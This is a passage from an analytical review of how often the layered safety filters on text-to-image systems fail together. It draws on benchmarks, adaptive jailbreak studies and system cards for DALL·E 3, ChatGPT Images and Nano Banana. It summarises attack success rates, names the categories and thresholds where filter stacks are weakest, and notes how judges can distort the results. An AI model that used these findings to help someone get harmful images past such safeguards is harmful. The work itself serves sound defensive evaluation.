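The two filters caught so few of the same prompts that one more or one fewer would change each estimate substantially. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, both filters caught two prompts, but φ would have been 0.09 if they had both caught one and 0.37 if they had both caught three. Independent filters with the observed catch rates would both catch two or more prompts in about 5% of such tests. The result for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is harder to explain by chance, since independent filters would both catch four or more in about 0.5% of tests.

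The text filter caught the same 11 prompts each time, so the five results can't be treated as separate experiments. The table shows 11 joint catches, compared with about three expected if the filters were independent, but the same four prompts could account for all of those catches. If the real sample was larger than 140, the estimates of φ would be about the same but more precise.

The image filter's decisions also depend on what the generator drew. An explicit prompt is easy for the text filter to recognise and likely to produce an explicit picture, while a vague prompt may pass the text filter and produce a harmless picture. This would make the two filters' decisions correlate even if each was equally good at recognising harm. Jang and colleagues counted every image that passed, harmful or not, so their figures can't separate this effect from a tendency of both filters to miss the same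 harmful content.

For these controls, the correlation makes little practical difference. Even complete overlap would raise the share of harmful prompts that gets past both filters on Stable Diffusion 1.5 only from 88.8% to 92.1%. On Yang's scale, the pair is equivalent to about 1.8 independent layers, but both layers are so weak that about nine in ten harmful prompts still get through.

### Why pass rates near 99% reveal little about dependence

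The culture-specific results contain even less information about φ. They fit 180 prompts, of which the text filter caught two. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the image filter also caught two. There are only three possible outcomes:

| Prompts caught by both | Share passing both | φ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.8% | −0.01 |
| 1 | 98.3% | 0.49 |
| 2 | 98.9% | 1.00 |

The two filters caught no prompts in common, so φ is −0.01. If they had caught one in common, φ would have been 0.49. Going from independence to perfect agreement would change the pass rate by about one percentage point. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, both filters caught the same prompt once, and φ was 0.22.

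Two filters can share a blind spot even when φ is near zero in this group. Suppose that 90% of the harmful requests to a product are ordinary and 10% are culture-specific. Each filter misses 10% of the ordinary requests and 99% of the culture-specific ones, and their misses are independent within each group. Each filter then misses 18.9% of all requests, and both miss 10.7%, about three times the 3.6% expected if their misses were independent across all requests. Over all requests, φ is 0.47. The correlation comes from the difference between the groups, so a benchmark that contains only prompts both filters nearly always miss can't detect it.

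These are also bypass rates, so they count an image that passes the filters even if it is harmless because the generator drew the green hat badly or left it out. Jang and colleagues had a language model rate images for a small set of South Asian symbols and practices. When given the regional description, the model rated the images from their full method 7.5 out of 10 for offensiveness on average, compared with 3.1 from the perspective of other regions. The generator therefore seems to draw at least some of these symbols recognisably, but the researchers did not measure how often it does so in the five pipelines.

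### Dialect as a contrasting case

Dialect affects the layers differently. When Kim and colleagues rewrote harmful prompts in African American English, the share that the open-source classifier caught rose by 16 percentage points. The share rose by 15 points for LatentGuard, another text filter, and fell by 3 points for OpenAI's moderation service. To check whether the filters were responding to dialect and not just to unfamiliar text, the researchers compared these changes with the effect of random typos that altered the prompts' embeddings by the same amount.

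If a developer combined OpenAI's service with the open-source classifier, the two would not both get worse on these prompts. However, the classifier's greater sensitivity also raised the share of harmless prompts it flagged by 17 percentage points.

Dialect had little effect on the generator, so when a filter misses a harmful prompt because of dialect, the generator will probably still draw the harmful image. An output classifier that receives only the image should be as likely as usual to catch it. Missing cultural knowledge is more likely to affect both filters, because the meaning of a green hat is as obscure in an image as in a prompt.

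### Filters and model-level defences across categories

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* avoids one weakness of the bypass rate by including only prompts that produced a harmful image. Zhang and colleagues started with 12,251 prompts, clarified the wording, removed near-duplicates, and tried the rest on two generators, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. They kept the 6,432 prompts whose images contained the intended harm. With no filters, they found that an average of 74% of the prompts in four shared categories produced risky images on eight open generators, compared with 32% for I2P.

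Each of the 6,432 prompts has a note describing what makes its pictures harmful. To judge a new image, the researchers ask a small multimodal language model whether the image shows what the note describes. The model was right 92% of the time in their tests.

Zhang and colleagues tested four filters and nine model-level defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For some of these safeguards, the table shows the share of prompts that still delivered a harmful image. NSFW-I and Q16 are output classifiers that use CLIP, while the safeguards in the last four rows change the generator or steer its sampling.

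| Safeguard | Explicit pornography | Terrifying content | Cartoon characters | Political figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 85% | 83% | 91% |
| NSFW-I | 17% | 84% | 82% | 91% |
| Q16 | 83% | 25% | 79% | 76% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 87% | 39% | 65% | 64% |
| UCE | 62% | 73% | 55% | 24% |
| MACE | 19% | 10% | 28% | 0.5% |
| TRCE | 3% | 30% | 16% | 6% |

NSFW-I and Q16 both depend on CLIP but have nearly opposite strengths on pornography and terrifying content. Filters that share an encoder can evidently still miss very different content, probably because their developers trained them to recognise different things. Neither filter detects copyrighted cartoon characters well, which may be due more to the original policy or training data than to the encoder.

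These differences affect which layers are worth combining. TRCE nearly eliminates pornography, but 30% of prompts for terrifying content still succeed. Adding NSFW-I would lower that rate only slightly. Adding Q16 would lower it to about 9% if Q16's misses were independent of TRCE's within the category. This is only a prediction, because Zhang and colleagues did not test filters and model-level defences together. The prompts that get past TRCE might also be the ones that Q16 handles worst.

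The more thorough defences again reduced image quality. MACE, a fine-tuning method for erasing many concepts at once, had the lowest rates for violent, disturbing and illegal content, but its FID score was 36.5, much worse than TRCE's 12.1. Several methods could not handle every category. RECE and SafetyDPO, for example, made the model unusable when the researchers tried to remove copyrighted or political material.

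Zhang and colleagues also combined all four filters: a word list, NSFW-Text-Classifier, NSFW-I and Q16. Averaged over the 14 subcategories, 79% of prompts delivered a harmful image with no filter, 11.9% with the word list alone, and 8.9% with all four filters. If the filters had failed independently within each subcategory, the four together would have let through only about 2.3%. On these numbers, the other three filters miss most of what the word list misses.

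However, the published numbers are inconsistent. For pictures of weapons and conflict, the full stack let through 18.1% of prompts while NSFW-Text-Classifier alone let through 11%, which should be impossible if any single filter can block an image. In the supplement, Zhang and colleagues report that the word list recognised 99.8% of the prompts about political figures, but in the main results 17.8% of those prompts delivered a harmful image despite the word list. Until someone resolves these inconsistencies, the apparent fourfold excess is weak evidence of correlated misses.

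The word list's score would probably not carry over to other prompts, because the researchers took its terms from the benchmark's own prompts, including every political figure, company logo and cartoon character in them. A list that a developer wrote without seeing the benchmark would miss more.

### What a fixed list of prompts can establish

A fixed list can show how often two layers miss the same requests, but only for the mix of requests on that list. A different mix can give a different φ even if neither layer changes, as in the example with 10% culture-specific requests. A developer estimating a product's joint miss rate therefore needs either a list that resembles the harmful requests its users make, or results for each category that can be reweighted to match those requests.

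The data for a better measurement already exist, because Jin and colleagues labelled both their images and the prompts that generated them. Someone could run the prompt filters on those prompts and the output classifiers on the corresponding images, then publish four counts for each pair of filters: harmful cases missed by both, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither. Readers could then calculate φ for any pair. Counting only harmful images would also exclude the harmless ones that inflate the bypass rate.

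No fixed list of prompts can rule out rare wordings that get past both filters and produce a harmful picture. Suppose one wording in 1,000 does this. A test with 140 random wordings has an 87% chance of finding no such wording, while someone who tries 1,000 has a 63% chance of finding at least one. Someone who learns from each refusal could need far fewer attempts.

The attack results for *T2I-RiskyPrompt* give some idea of how the choice of layers affects such a search. Zhang and colleagues found that MMA-Diffusion succeeded against the word list in many categories but did worse than any other method against NSFW-Text-Classifier. Methods based on language models did much better against that classifier. Combining the four filters made the pipeline more robust, but some attacks still got through.

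## Adaptive attacks on complete pipelines

To test how well a pipeline resists an attacker who can retry, researchers attack the whole pipeline, change the input after each refusal, and count the harmful images it returns.

In *Transstratal Adversarial Attack* (2025), Xie, Chen and colleagues searched for inputs that get past prompt filters, concept erasure and output classifiers at once. Their attack succeeded 85.6% of the time on average across 14 models, including Stable Diffusion, DALL·E and Midjourney, and 17 safety modules. Earlier attacks worked against single layers but largely failed against several combined. The new attack beat them by 73.5%. If that difference is in percentage points, the earlier attacks succeeded about 12% of the time.

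The earlier attacks' failure suggests that the layers complement each other, because an input that got past one layer was usually caught by another. The 85.6% success rate suggests that their blind spots overlap, because for most requests the search found some input that all the layers missed. But it doesn't show that the overlap is larger than chance would produce. If a filter and a classifier each miss 10% of the possible wordings of a request, independently, someone who tries 300 wordings has a 95% chance of finding at least one that passes both, even though φ is zero.

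### One filter or two

Running the same attack against one filter and then against two gives a better idea of what the extra layer adds. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 in *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability*. Their attack succeeded 45.3% of the time on average against text filters alone, 34.6% against image filters alone, and 33.6% against both.

The average success rate was only one percentage point lower against pairs of text and image filters than against image filters alone. This could mean that the image filters already stopped nearly everything the text filters would have, but the averages cover different sets of filters (three text filters, six image filters and seven pairs). The table compares some of the pairs with the individual filters in them.

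| Filters | Text filter alone | Image filter alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text and image moderation | 47.3% | 30.7% | 28.7% |
| Word list and Q16 | 48.7% | 34.3% | 30.7% |
| Word list and a small image classifier | 48.7% | 36.0% | 36.3% |
| CLIP-based text filter and the same image classifier | 40.0% | 36.0% | 43.7% |
| Average of all filters tested | 45.3% | 34.6% | 33.6% |

In the fourth row, the attack succeeded more often against the two filters together than against either one alone. Adding a second filter can't let more through on the same inputs, so this is probably chance, since the attack ran a new search each time and the generator is also random. The test appears to have used only 30 prompts, so each prompt accounts for more than three percentage points, and differences of one or two points mean very little.

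It's tempting to multiply 45.3% by 34.6%, get 15.7%, and conclude that the pairs let through twice as much as independent filters would. But these are attack success rates, so each already includes the chance that the attack produces a harmful picture at all, and multiplying them counts that chance twice. Let h be the success rate with no filters, t the rate with the text filter, and i the rate with the image filter. If the filters miss independently among the attempts that would otherwise succeed, then

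success rate with both = t × i / h

For OpenAI's pair, this predicts 14.5% if h is 100% and 28.5% if h is 51%. The observed rate was 28.7%, which would mean strong overlap in the first case and none in the second. Zhao and colleagues didn't run the attack with every filter off, so h is unknown.

Even with h, the formula would be only approximate, because the attack used different inputs against each set of filters. The attack did need more queries against OpenAI's text and image moderation together, about 10.3 per input, compared with about 7.5 against text moderation alone and 8.3 against image moderation alone.

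### When evading one filter exposes the input to another

A stack of filters could also stop more attacks than it would if the filters failed independently. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks*, argue that changing an input to get it past one filter can make another filter more likely to stop it. If this is common, the filters' misses are negatively correlated.

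Their argument gives each filter a score, f₁ or f₂, and the filter rejects the input when its score reaches zero. Suppose a small step of size ε moves the input in the direction that lowers f₁ fastest. The second score then changes by approximately

−ε ⟨∇f₁, ∇f₂⟩

∇f₁ and ∇f₂ are the directions in which the two scores rise fastest, and the bracket is their inner product, which is negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. When they do, evading the first filter pushes the input towards rejection by the second. If they point in broadly similar directions, the same step helps evade both filters. The mathematics is sound, but Wen and colleagues did not measure these directions in real filters, so it's unclear how often they are opposed.

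Their experiment on conflict supports only a weaker claim, that the filters have different weak points. Each of five fixed approaches worked better against some filters than others. One succeeded 71% of the time against a text filter and 56% against an image classifier. This variation is good for a stack, but it doesn't show that passing one filter raised the score on another. To show that, the researchers would need to record both filters' scores before and after the same change.

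Wen and colleagues also generated 10,000 random rewordings of explicit prompts and counted those that kept their meaning and passed every active filter. The share was 12.3% with a text filter, 2.7% after they added an image filter, and 0.4% after they added a filter that compares text and image. The image filter therefore passed about 22% of the rewordings that had survived the text filter. The two filters are independent if the image filter would also pass 22% of all rewordings that kept their meaning, but the study doesn't give that rate. Wen and colleagues describe the decline as multiplicative, which would suggest that the filters are independent, because the share would fall faster if passing one filter made a rewording less likely to pass another.

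The study's headline success rate of 99.63% comes from resubmitting inputs that had already worked once. With new inputs against DALL·E 3, the attack succeeded 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the prompt set. The study used Q16 and NudeNet, an open-source nudity detector, to judge the results, and both have serious problems in this role.

### Comparing automatic judges with people

*RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) checked how well the usual judges agree with people. Members of the team labelled about 1,300 generated images from several products as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation, and counted only explicit violations as harmful. Agreement among the annotators was only moderate on nudity (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect) and lower on violence, self-injury, suicide and hate (0.24 to 0.38).

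The table shows the results for nudity on images from four commercial systems: Leonardo.ai, OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-2, and Google's Nano Banana 2. Each cell gives precision, then recall. Precision is the share of a judge's flagged images that people also found explicit. Recall is the share of the explicit images that the judge flagged.

| Judge | Leonardo.ai | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
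|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% / 76% | 67% / 70% | 56% / 91% | 68% / 71% |
| InternVL2 | 70% / 83% | 35% / 79% | 29% / 95% | 33% / 95% |
| CLIP-NSFW | 70% / 95% | 25% / 11% | 28% / 77% | 63% / 57% |
| Q16 | 58% / 87% | 27% / 57% | 22% / 9% | 80% / 19% |
| NudeNet | 88% / 55% | 67% / 8% | 17% / 5% | 71% / 24% |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 81% / 73% | 60% / 11% | 50% / 14% | 11% / 5% |

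Kharlapenko and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a multimodal language model from Google, strict written criteria for each category. InternVL2 is an open multimodal language model.

The choice of judge can greatly change the measured rate of harmful images. People found 53 of the 189 images in the DALL·E 3 set explicit (28%). The precision and recall figures imply that NudeNet flagged about 6 images (3%), Gemini 55 (29%) and InternVL2 about 120 (63%). Gemini's total is close to the human count partly by luck, since its 18 false alarms roughly cancel its 16 misses.

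The results also depend on the cut-off. Gemini scores each image from 0 to 1, and the researchers used 0.7 as the cut-off for a violation. On a similar set of DALL·E 3 images, raising it to 0.8 reduced Gemini's recall from 77% to 9%. The choice of images also affects the exact percentages, because the researchers deliberately included many that Gemini had scored highly.

### Judges with the same blind spots as the filters

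NudeNet detected 55% of the explicit images from Leonardo.ai but only 8% of those from DALL·E 3. Stable Diffusion's safety checker detected 73% and 11%, respectively. Every image DALL·E 3 delivers has already passed its own safeguards. If those safeguards missed images independently of NudeNet, NudeNet should detect about its usual share of the explicit images that got through. It detected far fewer, which suggests that the images that get through a well-guarded product are often hard for other classifiers to detect too.

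The evidence is limited to 53 explicit images from DALL·E 3 and about 20 each from Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image-2. The pictures from Leonardo.ai may simply have been more blatant. The pattern also has exceptions, since InternVL2's recall held up on every system and CLIP-NSFW still found 77% of the explicit images from Nano Banana 2.

A judge with the same weaknesses as the filter will hide joint failures. In the extreme case, where the judge is the same classifier as the output filter with the same threshold, it will label every image that reaches the user as safe, and the measured attack success rate will be zero however harmful the images are. A milder version of this problem could affect the tests by Wen and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which kept the built-in safety checker on and used Q16 as a judge. Both classifiers work from CLIP embeddings of the image. If a harmful image's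 embedding resembles that of a harmless one, the image may pass the checker and then not be counted as a successful attack.

Shared design can also lead a test to overcount joint failures. Suppose a filter blocks images that score above 0.8, and the judge uses the same score but classifies anything above 0.5 as harmful. The judge will then count every delivered image between 0.5 and 0.8 as a miss, including harmless beach photographs. The test will record a joint failure of the whole stack for these photographs, even though every layer was right to pass them.

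An adaptive attack makes this worse because it optimizes for whatever the judge scores as a success. When Kharlapenko and colleagues reran one earlier method with the classifier it was designed to satisfy, the classifier classified every attempt as a success, but Gemini classified none as successful under the strict criteria.

Zhao and colleagues tested their judge, GPT-4o, against labels from three human annotators. It flagged 93.7% of the harmful images and no harmless ones. But they generated the test images with Stable Diffusion's safety checker off and discarded any image on which the annotators disagreed. This was probably an easy test, since several judges did much worse on images from better-guarded systems. In the comparison that used OpenAI's moderation, OpenAI built both the filters and the judge.

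Kharlapenko and colleagues reduced the problem by having people check the images that Gemini flagged. This removes false alarms but not misses, as in the pipeline test by Jin and colleagues. Gemini also guided their search, so the search may never have explored the kinds of images Gemini misses, and one of the targets, Nano Banana 2, comes from the same company as Gemini. The team compared Gemini with six other models on 582 labelled images and found agreement of 75% to 84%. This offers some reassurance, but those images also came from the Gemini-guided search.

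### Earlier attacks on commercial products

The researchers then reran earlier attacks and scored them more strictly. SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt succeeded 92% to 100% of the time on open generators, close to their published results. On DALL·E 3, all three succeeded 0% of the time, even when scored by their own judges, so this drop came from the change of target rather than the stricter scoring.

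The choice of judge mattered more for methods that train a model to write the attacks. On an open generator, a reimplementation of one such method, FGPI, succeeded on 55 of 75 prompts according to its own judge but on only 5 according to Gemini. On DALL·E 3, RPG-RT succeeded on 17 of 33 prompts according to NudeNet, while Gemini flagged only 3 images as harmful in 990 calls (0.3%). Part of that drop comes from counting images instead of prompts, since the 3 images could come from up to 3 of the 33 prompts (9%). Training RPG-RT with the better judge raised its rate to 1.7% of images.

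These reruns were best-effort reproductions, and some of the original code and prompts were unavailable. The test on an open generator doesn't directly contradict the 86% success rate that the original FGPI paper reported on DALL·E 3. Wen and colleagues found that SneakyPrompt succeeded 21% of the time on DALL·E 3, while Kharlapenko and colleagues found 0%, although both used the same collection of prompts and NudeNet as a judge. The difference is unexplained, but OpenAI may have changed the service between the tests, or the two teams may have run the attack differently.

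Kharlapenko and colleagues' new method succeeded more often than the methods they reran, but it still failed most of the time. Its highest success rate for nudity on the three best-guarded products was 13.3% after human checking. Using Gemini's labels alone, it would have been 24.4%. On Leonardo.ai, the human-checked rate was 40.1%. The table gives the success rates by category.

| Category | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
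|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

People checked the successes for nudity and for self-injury on DALL·E 3. The other figures are estimates, calculated by multiplying Gemini's success rate by its precision in each category. The 13% ceiling therefore applies only to nudity. Pictures like the one of the stabbing victim got through about one time in five on two of the products.

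Complete products are weaker against some categories of content than others, as are the separate filters in the fixed-prompt benchmarks. Nano Banana 2 was much weaker on self-injury than on nudity, and GPT-Image-2 was weakest on hate. The rates for DALL·E 3 are harder to compare across categories, because the researchers used a different model to write the prompts for violence and self-injury.

### Tightening one threshold

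To isolate the effect of strictness, Kharlapenko and colleagues built their own pipeline from an open generator, FLUX.2 [klein], and OpenAI's moderation service. They changed only the moderation threshold for sexual content. The pipeline blocked material that scored at or above the threshold, which was 0.85 in the permissive setting and 0.05 in the strict one.

Attacks trained at the permissive setting stopped working at the strict one:

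| Attack, trained with Gemini as judge | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| FGPI reimplementation | 8.3% of images | 0% |
| Curiosity-driven red-teaming | 13.0% of images | 0% |

The zero for the FGPI reimplementation comes from about 375 images, so the true rate could be as high as 0.8%. Training directly at the strict setting didn't help, because there were too few successes to learn from. Data collection produced 51 harmful images from 1,444 calls at the permissive setting and 3 from 1,550 at the strict one, about one-eighteenth the rate.

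The researchers' own attack regained some success when adapted to the strict setting, working on an average of 4.75% of prompts as evaluated by Gemini. The zeros in the table are therefore partly because the attacks were adapted to a weaker filter.

In most of the comparisons by Zhao and colleagues, changing the filter's cut-off had more effect on this pipeline than adding a second filter. A developer who adds a layer without checking how strict the existing ones are may miss a more effective change. But the study doesn't report how many harmless requests the strict setting refused, and a cut-off of 0.05 could refuse many. Without that figure, it's unclear whether a stricter filter is better than a second one when both refuse the same number of harmless requests.

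### Why 85.6% and 13% are compatible

The success rates of 85.6% and 13% measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Kharlapenko and colleagues note that published results aren't comparable even for DALL·E 3 alone, because studies differ in the product version, number of attempts, denominator, harm category and judge.

The most obvious difference is in the targets. *Transstratal Adversarial Attack* reports an average over 14 models, while the 13% is for one category on one commercial product. An attack that always worked on 12 of 14 models and never on the other two would average 86%. SneakyPrompt's results, 100% on an open generator and 0% on DALL·E 3, show that gaps this large occur.

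Persistence can produce a similar difference. If each new prompt has a 13% chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 14 prompts has an 86% chance of at least one success. But a prompt that works once may not work again. When Zhao and colleagues resubmitted their inputs to the pipeline with both of OpenAI's filters, the success rate fell from 28.7% to 21.3%.

Even within one experiment, the success rate depends on what is counted. The 13.3% figure is the share of prompts for which at least one of three images was explicit. The share of images that were explicit could be as low as 4.4%, while the rate would be 100% if the measure were whether the attacker ever obtained an explicit picture from DALL·E 3. The rate also depends on the judge. It was 24.4% when judged by Gemini and 13.3% when checked by humans.

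Neither success rate can be converted into φ, because calculating φ requires every layer's decision on the same inputs. Outsiders who attack a commercial product usually learn only that it refused, so the developer is the one in a position to measure φ.

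## What developers publish about their own layers

Some developers publish results for their own layers in a system card, a document describing a product's safeguards and their test results. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) is an early example, and the company's later cards give far more detail than Google's. The table lists the checks each card describes, roughly in the order they act, and the kinds of results each card gives.

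| Product | Checks | Results for single layers | Results for the whole stack | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 (sexual content) | Chat model, prompt classifiers and word lists, prompt rewriting, output classifiers | Output classifier | One set of prompts | Output classifier only |
| GPT-4o image generation | Chat model, prompt filter, output classifiers and monitor | None, but with and without the chat model | Yes | Yes |
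| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | Prompt classifiers, monitor on inputs, monitor on output | Prompt layer and image layer | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | Language-model check on the prompt, monitor on inputs, monitor on output | No | Yes, by category | No |
| Google's Nano Banana models | "Safety filtering", with no order given | No | No | No |

### Catches by layer in ChatGPT Images 2.0

The card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 gives a joint figure for the safety layers, which nearly all the other studies lack. OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to produce forbidden content. An automated grader judged each image ten times and rated 685 harmful by consensus. For each of the 685, OpenAI then checked whether the prompt layer would have stopped it and whether the image layer would have. Both layers were therefore tested on the same harmful cases, which is necessary to calculate φ.

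The card gives a total for each layer and for the two together. The four counts in the middle of this table come from subtracting those totals, and the last two rows are calculated from the four counts. Thinking mode is the version that reasons and searches the web before it generates an image.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Harmful images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
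| Caught by both layers | 469 | 173 |
| Caught by the image layer only | 129 | 184 |
| Caught by the prompt layer only | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed by both, if independent | 20 | 56 |
| φ | 0.08 | 0.02 |

In standard mode, the image layer missed 12.7% of the harmful images and the prompt layer missed 22.8%. Given those rates, the share missed by both layers could be anywhere from 0% to 12.7%. It would be 2.9% if the layers failed independently, but it was 3.9%. On Yang's scale, the pair is equivalent to about 1.8 independent layers.

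The image layer caught 88.7% of the images whose prompts the prompt layer had flagged, and 82.7% of the others. A difference that large would turn up by chance in about one test in 20, so the two layers' misses may not be correlated at all. If the grader's labels are right, a strong correlation on these prompts is very unlikely.

That condition matters a lot because there are so few joint misses. If the grader wrongly passed 50 harmful images, about 2% of the 2,427 it called harmless, and both layers missed all 50, φ would be 0.30. If instead 10 of the 27 joint misses were really harmless, φ would be about zero. Taking ten judgements per image reduces random errors but doesn't correct errors the grader makes consistently. OpenAI doesn't name the grader, so outsiders can't tell whether it is related to the monitor it helps to evaluate.

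It's also unclear what the prompt layer includes. The product checks text twice, first with classifiers and then with the monitor that later inspects the image, but the results have only one column for prompts. If that column includes the monitor's check on the text, the same model contributed to both layers' results.

### Fewer harmful images, but harder ones

OpenAI trained thinking mode to turn harmful requests into harmless ones, and it produced harmful images less than a third as often as standard mode did. But the share of all attempts in which a harmful image got past both layers was nearly the same, at 0.84% in thinking mode and 0.87% in standard mode.

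The two layers missed 12.5% of thinking mode's harmful images, compared with 3.9% in standard mode. At their usual miss rate, only 0.26% of attempts would have got through. The actual result is close to what would happen if thinking mode fixed only the requests that the other layers would have stopped anyway.

This is the clearest sign of correlated failure in any of these cards, and φ between the two filters does not reflect it. In thinking mode, the filters' misses were almost independent, but both filters did worse on the images that remained. The model's training and the filters seem to handle the same easy requests. Alternatively, thinking mode may change how a harmful picture looks and make it harder to recognise.

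The counts are small, and the 464 images aren't all independent because OpenAI ran the same prompts more than once in thinking mode to collect enough harmful images. Chance could plausibly hide a drop of about 40% in the final rate or a rise of about 50%, but it is unlikely to hide the 70% drop that an unchanged miss rate would have produced.

The card has no figures for false refusals. OpenAI could calculate one kind of false refusal from the same test by counting how many of the 2,427 harmless images each layer flagged, although the prompts behind them were all attempts to get forbidden content.

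### Adding a chat model to GPT-4o's filters

The addendum on GPT-4o's image generation reports OpenAI's results for the filters alone and for the filters plus the chat model. In ChatGPT, the chat model reads the request first and can decline to call the image generator. If it calls the generator, classifiers check the prompt, and further classifiers and a reasoning monitor check the finished image.

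The test requests came from three sources: people who tried to get forbidden images (manual red teaming), synthetic conversations designed to test each part of the policy, and text prompts meant to resemble real use. The last two rows of the table cover subsets of the manual red teaming requests.

| Test set | Unsafe output, filters only | Unsafe output, with chat model | False refusals, filters only | False refusals, with chat model |
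|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual red teaming | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Synthetic conversations | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Violent, abusive or hateful | 8.6% | 4.8% | 8.3% | 20.5% |
| Erotic | 2.9% | 2.1% | 8.8% | 11.6% |

In the manual tests, the chat model prevented 36% of the unsafe outputs that the filters would have let through. It prevented 19% in the synthetic conversations and 4% in the real-world scenarios. The share was highest for violent, abusive or hateful images, at 44%, but the product also refused about one in five permitted requests in that category.

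Refusing at random would also reduce unsafe outputs, so the chat model's refusals of permitted requests matter too. In the manual tests, it refused 9% of the permitted requests that the filters allowed, a quarter of its rate on unsafe outputs, so it can distinguish the two to some extent. The addendum doesn't show whether unsafe outputs would have fallen below 2.9% if OpenAI had instead made the existing filters strict enough to refuse 14.4% of permitted requests.

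These results don't determine how much the layers' failures overlap, because OpenAI doesn't report how many harmful requests the chat model would stop by itself. In the manual tests, that share could be anywhere from 1.6% to 97.1%. If it is 36%, the chat model does equally well on the requests the filters miss and on the rest, and φ is zero. If it is 90%, the requests the filters miss are much harder for the chat model too, and φ is 0.39. If it is 10%, the chat model does better on the requests the filters miss than on the rest, and φ is −0.18. The unsafe rates also depend on the generator, because a request that produces a harmless picture counts as safe even if every filter missed it.

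The stack let through the largest share of unsafe images in the real-world scenarios, where it also refused the fewest harmless requests. OpenAI doesn't discuss the difference, but one possible reason is that ordinary prompts contain fewer warning signs than those written by testers, so the layers block less content, whether harmful or harmless.

Some published scores are also hard to interpret. The addendum gives a safety score of 99.9% on 25 manual examples involving instructions for illicit activities, but a share of 25 yes-or-no results has to be a multiple of 4%. The scores may be averages over repeated runs.

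### An output classifier trained on a prompt filter's labels

The DALL·E 3 card describes how one layer can pass its errors to another during development. OpenAI needed labelled pictures to train an output classifier for nudity and sexual content, a small network on top of CLIP's image encoder. At first, OpenAI labelled a picture unsafe if a text moderation service had flagged its prompt.

OpenAI noticed that flagged prompts often produced harmless pictures, which made the labels noisy. The opposite error would matter more for joint misses. When a prompt that the text service had passed produced a sexual picture, that picture was labeled safe, and an output classifier trained on such labels would tend to miss the same kind of picture.

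OpenAI corrected the labels with a Microsoft service that examines the pictures themselves, and used 1,024 manual checks to choose the cut-off. With the corrected labels, the classifier caught 89.8% of the sexual images from an early trial of the product, up from 83.0%. False alarms on another test set fell from 16.9% to 9.6%. Later changes, including training on pictures with only a small offensive region, raised the catch rate to 93.9%. Of 64 difficult images, the classifier caught one at the start and 50 by the end.

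These figures show that the output classifier improved, but they don't measure how much its misses overlapped with those of the prompt filter. Relabelling probably reduced the overlap with the text service, though it may have given the classifier some of the Microsoft service's blind spots.

DALL·E 3 also used this classifier to steer images away from sexual content. When the classifier flagged an image, the product ran the prompt again with the steering applied. If the classifier missed a sexual image, both safeguards failed, because the second attempt never started. After OpenAI added the steering, prompts chosen to produce unintended sexual content did so 0.7% of the time.

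### Categories where the whole stack is weak

For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI reports only the final outcome of each test prompt: a safe image, a block, or an unsafe image shown to the user. The table gives some of the results for Sunburst, one of the product's two models. The last column is the number of unsafe images shown divided by the total of those shown and those blocked.

| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Share of unsafe cases missed |
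|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 3.8% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 4.8% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 6.2% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 22% |

Most sexual prompts would lead to unsafe images without the filters, which catch nearly all of them. Most wrongdoing prompts lead to safe images even without filters, but the filters miss more than a fifth of the unsafe cases. The percentages fit 193 sexual prompts and 245 wrongdoing prompts, which would mean that the filters missed 1 of 173 unsafe sexual cases and 7 of 32 unsafe wrongdoing cases. The other model (Flare) and the older ChatGPT Images 2.0 show a similar gap between the two categories.

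Correlated misses are likely in a category where unsafe requests get past every layer this often. The prompt check and the monitor may both fail to recognise a diagram as instructions for a crime, or both may follow a policy that defines unsafe content differently from the grader's. Results for each layer would help distinguish these explanations, but the card gives none. Its "blocked" column may also include requests that would have produced a harmless picture. If so, the filters miss a larger share of the truly unsafe cases than the reported figures suggest.

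### Google's model cards

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) covers the model known as Nano Banana Pro. Its list of safeguards includes filtering the training data, several kinds of training, and "product-level mitigations such as safety filtering". Google DeepMind repeats the list in *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), on Nano Banana 2, and in *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), on a smaller version.

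None of the three cards states how many filters there are or whether they check the prompt, the image or both. All three describe safety testing, including red teaming by specialists, but give no results. They do compare image quality with that of competitors' models on many tests, with margins of error.

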